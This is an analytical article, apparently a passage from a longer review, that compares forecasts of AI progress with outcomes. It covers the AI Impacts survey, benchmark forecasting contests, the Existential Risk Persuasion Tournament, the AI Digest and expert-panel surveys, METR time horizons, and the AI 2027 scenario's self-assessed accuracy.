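The seven tasks with medians up to 2026 are the fairest test, because machines could have been early or late on them. The forecasts for these tasks erred in both directions, mostly by a few years. Robots progressed more slowly than researchers expected, and programs that write progressed faster. The Putnam forecast was off by about 25 years, but it shouldn't be treated as typical, because a task with a median of 2050 can't yet count as late. The DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student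 had scored 90, though the problems had been public for almost a year. Researchers had already corrected much of the error by 2023, when they gave AI at least an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years.

Several verdicts depend on the exact wording of the tasks, which Grace and colleagues print in full. The Python task allows a program only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but Codex had learned from a huge amount of public code, much of which contained the standard sorting methods. The history essay has to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied passages. Many schools now also use software that tries to recognize AI writing, and an essay might pass one check and fail the other. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, received a list of the pieces in play instead of finding them in a picture.

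Even the milestones reached later than forecast may not show that the forecasts were wrong, because the survey question was about what leading laboratories could do if they tried, and those laboratories had little reason to spend a year on a task like playing Angry Birds.

The forecasts for two tasks added in 2023 already look like underestimates of AI. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that takes payments without human help, and the same chance that it could improve an existing language model by further training, also without help. Coding agents were doing such work by 2026, although the website must handle payments securely, and people can disagree about what is secure enough.

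### A famous unsolved problem

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a much harder task, in which an AI system must solve one problem from a list of famous open problems "without more input from humans". The list could include the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians have solved only one of the seven. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved a problem from the list. In the 2024 round, the median date for solving one was about 2054.

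In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model it has not released had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether these equations always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. It is still unsettled whether the result qualifies for the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after a recognized journal has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

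The survey's milestone doesn't require a prize. If mathematicians confirm a full solution and the model worked without help, the milestone was reached about 28 years before the median date and less than two years after researchers made that forecast. If people chose the approach or repaired the proof, a critic could cite the words "without more input" to deny that it was reached. A list of unsolved problems can also include much easier ones than Navier–Stokes, so another result might meet the wording first.

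Other experts had expected a similar but less demanding achievement sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040.

### Who answers, and why they might be wrong

The usual criticism is that few people reply. Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts says a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this bias, Grace's team paid respondents $50, sent several reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

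For the 2023 round, the team also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. More replies from that group would have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

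Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample. It also means most answers came from people who had not studied the question closely.

The survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 round accept this, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Staff at these companies know about unreleased models and might name earlier dates. The companies' leaders do, since Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what those leaders predict. But the leaders gain from excitement about their products, and employees may not share their views.

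The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they came out. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a newer but much smaller poll of 103 researchers, conducted in October 2026, about AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. About 22% said it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. This definition is looser than that of HLMI, which includes physical tasks, so the poll doesn't show that the HLMI date has moved again.

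Finally, respondents get $50 regardless of how accurate their forecasts are, and the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire. Grace accepts that the results are rough estimates, but argues that governments will act on someone's guess about AI anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It would have been practical to offer researchers a reward in 2023 for being right about a payment website by 2028, though not for being right about 2047. Some forecasting panels do pay for accuracy on questions that look about five years ahead.

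## Forecasting tournaments and panels with scored results

Most of the dates predicted in the AI Impacts survey are still decades away. Since 2021, other groups have collected forecasts about AI that can be checked within months or a few years. The organizers decide in advance how each question will be settled and keep every answer, and some pay forecasters for accuracy.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

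In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which his own group had released, contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions that a system must answer without a list of choices. MMLU contains multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, some at professional level. The third tested whether a system could recognize actions in short videos, and the fourth whether it could recognize pictures that someone had altered slightly to fool it.

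Steinhardt used Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave a probability distribution for each score. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four dates, or about $20 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
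| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. On MATH, they had expected 52% in June 2025, and AI came within two points of that three years early. Steinhardt would have done worse, since in 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected AI to solve more than half of the MATH problems by 2025. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

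The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The best score before then was about 7%, so if Google had announced Minerva a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been a small overestimate. The forecasts for later years would still have been far too low.

Poor pay could also have hurt the forecasts, as could Hypermind's clumsy website, which limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They worked without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

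### The second year

After these results, Steinhardt urged other researchers to publish forecasts, and he published his own in July 2022. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how he and his research group spent an hour forecasting the scores for June 2023.

For MATH they began with the trend. The best score had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about fifteen months, or 2.9 points a month, and another year at that rate would give 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big gain, so Steinhardt guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, which gives 71%. The group also listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as more mathematical training text and a better method of choosing among a model's several attempts at a problem. They thought a laboratory that tried to improve the score would gain about 21 points, which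 again gives 71%. Steinhardt allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, noticed that the Metaculus median was 74%, and settled on 73%.

For MMLU he used a simple piece of arithmetic. Google DeepMind's forerunner DeepMind held the record of 67.5% with its Chinchilla model, but Minerva did much better on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Taking the better model for each group of subjects would give

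67.5% + (75.0% − 54.9%) × 19/57 = 74.2%

without any new invention. Steinhardt's median was 82%. Hypermind's was 72.5%, less than the two existing models could have scored together.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 set the MMLU record. One participant in the Hypermind contest later commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Even a careful outside forecaster can lack information that some people in the industry already have.

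Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH had happened, but he had forgotten that newer models would not only be larger but also learn from more text. He ranked Metaculus first, himself slightly behind, then the AI experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in that order, and Hypermind last.

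The two middle places in this ranking are less secure. The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt judged its forecasts mainly against another forecast, the one Metaculus users made for 2024 a year later. Later results support his conclusion that the tournament's forecasts were too low. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best result before 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The tournament's experts had given a median of 80% for 2024. Steinhardt's own median for that year, 80.7%, was hardly better, and Metaculus users had expected only 88% by the middle of 2025.

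Sarma and colleagues cite this contest as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for that conclusion. Steinhardt, the researcher who improved most clearly, would also have settled any dispute about the MATH result, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

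### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and many shorter-range developments in the same fields. About half were superforecasters and half were subject experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the numbers. The difference is too small to affect any comparison between the groups.

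*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. The organizers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

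By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI benchmarks or contests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
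| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

(QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about passages several thousand words long.)

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The experts' errors on the three benchmarks were mild. If their figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, such results should occur about once in every two to five tries, and the only suspicious sign is that all three errors were in the same direction. The superforecasters' errors where their figures were 7% and 9% are harder to attribute to chance.

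If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios in the last column would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But the outcomes were far from independent, so the combined ratio should be somewhere between about four, the ratio for the Olympiad alone, and 65, probably closer to four.

The superforecasters erred partly because they did not know how good AI already was. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, their first-round forecasts put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55% because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just scored 50%. Their later forecasts were higher. At least one participant cited the result of Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

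### The other questions in the tournament

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and the worst group of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse and would have placed in the third percentile of the tournament.

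Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

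In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. General optimism about one's own subject would produce the same pattern, so the AI results alone can't establish that the experts had special insight into AI. Nor can the errors be explained by simple pessimism about technology, since participants in the same tournament also greatly overestimated some progress.

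Individual participants did not beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

Many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple methods do well on both. The result therefore does not mean that extending a straight line would have predicted progress in AI. Simple methods can do badly on other questions, such as those about scores on the MATH benchmark. A line through the scores known on 29 June 2022 would have been almost flat, while one drawn two days later at 2.9 points a month would have passed 100% before the end of 2023. Anyone extrapolating still has to choose a starting point, a measure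 and the shape of the curve.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their opinions about long-term risk, so nobody can yet use the tournament to decide whose long-term views to trust. A larger set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

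### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, whereas the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey at about the same time gave 2042. Three-quarters put the chance of HLMI leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. The respondents competed on a public leaderboard, where Cotra came third.

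In five questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark related to AI research. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
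| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Respondents underestimated AI scores by 13 points on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench, and overestimated them by seven on SWE-bench Verified. Their ranges were well calibrated, with an average of 81% containing the actual result across the five benchmarks, but with only five outcomes, one surprise could have lowered that average considerably.

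Some of these figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was very accurate because it combined the two groups. On RE-Bench, the result came from a Gemini model that had attempted five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks that other companies' latest models might have scored higher. The OSWorld tasks changed during the year, so its early and late scores are not strictly comparable.

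Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the overestimate on that benchmark. Epoch doubted this because earlier estimates had put the share of faulty problems at 5 to 10%. But The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports a later audit by OpenAI of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a system that wrote perfect code could have scored as little as 84%, which is below the forecast of 88%.

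Respondents' largest error was on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because the OpenAI portion came from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have raised it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

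Participants expected faster progress than almost any other surveyed group, so their good results on the benchmark questions don't show that forecasters in general had become accurate. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly lower on these questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, people with different long-run views did not differ clearly in accuracy over a year or two.

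### Risk levels and a biology test

The AI Digest survey also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for models acting on their own, and 30% that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier score for these medians is

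(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. (OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, before the year was out.) These were also forecasts of what a company would decide to announce about its own products, and some respondents expected it to be reluctant.

Epoch connects the low figure for weapons with a study from earlier in 2025, in which biologists and superforecasters greatly underestimated how much AI could help with biological work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when an AI model would match a leading team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The experts' typical answer was around 2030, but a model tested in 2025 already performed at that level.

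The forecast was off by about five years, on a test so new that forecasters had no series of past scores to extrapolate from. The error also concerned only test performance. Answering virologists' questions well does not show that a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year series of monthly surveys. Its panel, from which Murphy and colleagues drew their forecast about the Millennium problems, has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, a much broader group than the readers of AI Digest. Most of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, so the results so far are few and partial.

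One early question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in November and December 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

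A reader objected in a comment that this score rested on 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 (7%), and between them they had solved three (20%). GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). The reader argued that it had therefore added only two problems to what AI could already do, a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. All of these figures are correct, but the 20% combines the results of four models, while the 7% and 33% are scores for single models.

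The question was about the best single model, so 7% is the right starting point. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck can easily raise a score. A model that solves hard problems of this kind 20% of the time would get at least five out of fifteen in about one try in six, and one that solves them 14% of the time would do so in about one try in twenty. The institute points out that later sets of problems may bring lower scores, but the question uses the highest score, so it will settle at 33% or above. The median forecast for 2026 is therefore already too low under the rules. It is much less certain whether AI has really reached the level that the experts expected for 2030.

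The panel did worse on FrontierMath. In its first surveys, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. AI saturated the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026, more than four years before that deadline. The formal result may depend on whether the organizers use the corrected problems, but it's hard to see how the majority could be right under either version.

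The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. With more than seven months left in the year, this was already above the public's forecast and about twenty minutes below the experts'.

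This question is still open. The longest horizon on record cannot decrease, so only the low forecasts can be proved wrong before the end of December.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts this time. They forecast an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The panel also rates AI's expected effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, though these ratings can't be scored until then. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts.

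### Errors as trend data accumulated

In 2021 MATH and MMLU were new, and forecasters had hardly any past scores to work from. By 2025 they had several years of results on many benchmarks. Raw errors in percentage points are a poor guide to whether this helped, because some benchmarks moved much further than others and the room for error shrinks as scores approach 100%. A better measure is the share of the actual gain that the median forecast anticipated,

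(forecast − starting score) / (result − starting score).

A perfect forecast gets 100%, and a higher figure means an overestimate.

| Benchmark and date forecast | Forecasters | Share of the gain anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 13% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind | 72% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 118% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 26% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt | 77% |
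| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 57% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 74% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 94% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 127% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | expert panel | at most 27% |

The clearest improvement within one group is Hypermind's on MATH, from 13% to 72% in a year. On MMLU, the same company's forecasters missed by more points in the second year than in the first. The AI Digest figures are much better than those from 2021, but they come from volunteers who already believed that AI was advancing quickly. The broader expert panel, which answered a year later with more data, anticipated about a quarter of the gain on LiveCodeBench Pro. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to differences in who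 answered. Only a group that keeps the same members for several years can distinguish better forecasting from a change in respondents, and the panel should eventually be able to do so.

The number of past results also doesn't predict the size of the error very well. FrontierMath had almost no past results at the end of 2024, but the median forecast was nearly perfect, partly by accident. Respondents missed by 20 points on Cybench even though it had a usable trend, partly because many of them did not extend it.

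METR's time horizons are the longest and most regular series that any of these forecasters had. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published three months before the panel's survey, put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rates, it would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.7 hours by the end of December at the rate since 2019, or about 11 hours at the rate since 2024. A correction that METR made in March would lower the 11-hour figure somewhat. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 are close to the slower trend. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of the 50% horizon that already looked too conservative by early March. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which the slower trend would not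 have reached until the second week of November.

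## Scenarios and personal forecasts graded by their authors

People who publish forecasts on their own choose what to predict, and if they look back later, they often decide which claims count most and how well each one did. Tournament organizers, by contrast, fix the questions and the scoring rule before anyone knows the answers.

Scenarios, which are stories of how events might unfold, give their authors the most freedom in grading. They usually include no probabilities, so a Brier score can't be calculated. Nobody should expect every part of a scenario to come true either. If a scenario makes twenty independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The grader therefore has to decide how closely events must match the scenario for it to count as accurate.

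Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has written the two best-known scenarios about AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), he explains how he uses them. He writes a detailed story, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or have diverged from it completely. If they are on track, he estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story and adjusts his next forecast to match. His speed estimate is a number others can dispute, but whether events are "roughly on track" is his own judgment.

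### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published his first scenario as a blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he had helped write Kokotajlo's second scenario.

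In the essay, Kokotajlo underestimated AI in some areas and overestimated it in others. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero program ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to be very effective, but one of his later co-authors, quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, conceded that it "hasn't been as effective as feared".

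The essay stopped before the point when AI might start to speed up its own development. Its success is therefore weak evidence about the second scenario, which is mostly about what happens after that point.

### AI 2027 and the pace of events

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and two others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and AI overtakes the best people at almost everything by about the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality". The year in the title was the one they thought most likely, not their median. A forecaster's median will be well after the most likely year if they also see a serious chance that the milestone is decades away.

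The authors grade the scenario mainly by its pace. A grade of 65% means events are moving at 65% of the speed in the story, so twelve months of predicted progress take about eighteen months (12/0.65).

AI 2027 scored about 65% for 2025 when its authors graded it in February 2026. According to the Observer (2026), they also moved the likely arrival of general AI to between 2029 and 2032. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-center construction. The authors estimated that uplift, the speedup that AI gives to people developing AI, was only 17% of what they had predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80%. Because the components differ so much, the grade depends largely on how they are weighted. A simple average of these two figures is about 49%, and an average that gives revenue four times the weight is about 67%. One of the graders replied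 that revenue had since passed the forecast. He was right, since the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

In August 2026 the authors raised the grade to 70–90%, but the two grades are hard to compare because the list of claims had changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and left out the computing budget of the story's main Chinese company for lack of data. The authors had also lowered their estimate of the uplift at the start of the story, which reduced the pace on that measure without any change in the world.

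They acknowledged several failures. They thought the story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but the mid-2026 section looked like a miss. In the story, China merges its AI projects, but this had apparently not happened, and the leading American companies were not yet secure against criminal hackers and insiders. They called the public's attention to AI their biggest error, then wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. They may have, but a tournament forecaster can't question the measure after seeing the result. They also accepted their claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind, although the index they consulted showed a gap of four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the story with data on real work inside AI companies and is much harsher.

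### Later dates, then earlier ones

Since *AI 2027* came out, its authors have given dates for three milestones that press reports often mix up. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. (The superhuman coder in the story is slightly more capable than this.) A superhuman AI researcher would be worth more to the company than the best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI would match or beat leading experts at almost every cognitive task.

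| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | superhuman coder | March 2027, in the story |
| 2025 | Lifland | superhuman coder | median 2030 |
| about January 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | automated coder | median January 2029 |
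| August 2026 | Lifland | automated coder | median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | all the authors | superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |

After newspapers misreported the later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of 2027. By April the dates were moving earlier again, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues still gave very wide 80% ranges for the arrival of the automated coder, from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

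The August forecasts relied most on coding uplift. If AI makes programmers *U* times as fast, the simple version of the method assumes that *U* − 1 doubles every *D* months. The wait for an automated coder is then

*D* × log₂[(*U* at the milestone − 1)/(*U* today − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone. That puts the milestone 21 months away, in May 2028. In the full model, growth speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in a survey, which would give September 2027. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would give the spring of 2030.

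Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favored numbers that fitted their existing views. Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier to account for the grade of *AI 2027*. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

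The largest revision came three months later. In November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as in earlier years (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). They would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

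If progress is *s* times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI is 1 + 0.8(*s* − 1). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's central estimate of *s* as about 1.9, which makes the speedup from AI about 1.72. At the bottom of METR's range, the speedup would be 1.24, which is much less surprising.

Lifland and his co-authors then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7, and half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This method deserves the least trust of those they tried, because it relies on the few runs that were improbable under their model, and they could not determine why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Overall, the authors gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

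Outsiders can't check the main evidence because Anthropic redacted it as commercially sensitive. A skeptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought many people were catching up on changes they should have made months earlier.

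If top-expert-dominating AI doesn't arrive before 2028, that will count against the authors, but less than their critics may claim. Zvi, in *AI #194*, compares it to the credibility that Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. For a skeptic who gives such AI a 5% chance of arriving by then, its absence would be 1.5 to 2.7 times as probable on the skeptic's view as on the authors', while its arrival would be 7 to 13 times as probable on the authors' view as on the skeptic's. However, the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The authors are urging companies to slow it, and if the companies agree, nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

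### Todd and Cotra grade themselves

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

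Todd argued in March 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. He now thinks he was too cautious. He counts about three of his informal forecasts for the end of 2026 as on track and three or four as too slow. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. He calls that forecast "woefully off", though mathematicians have not yet validated OpenAI's claim to have solved one.

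He offers two explanations. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, but on the usual S-shaped curve it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

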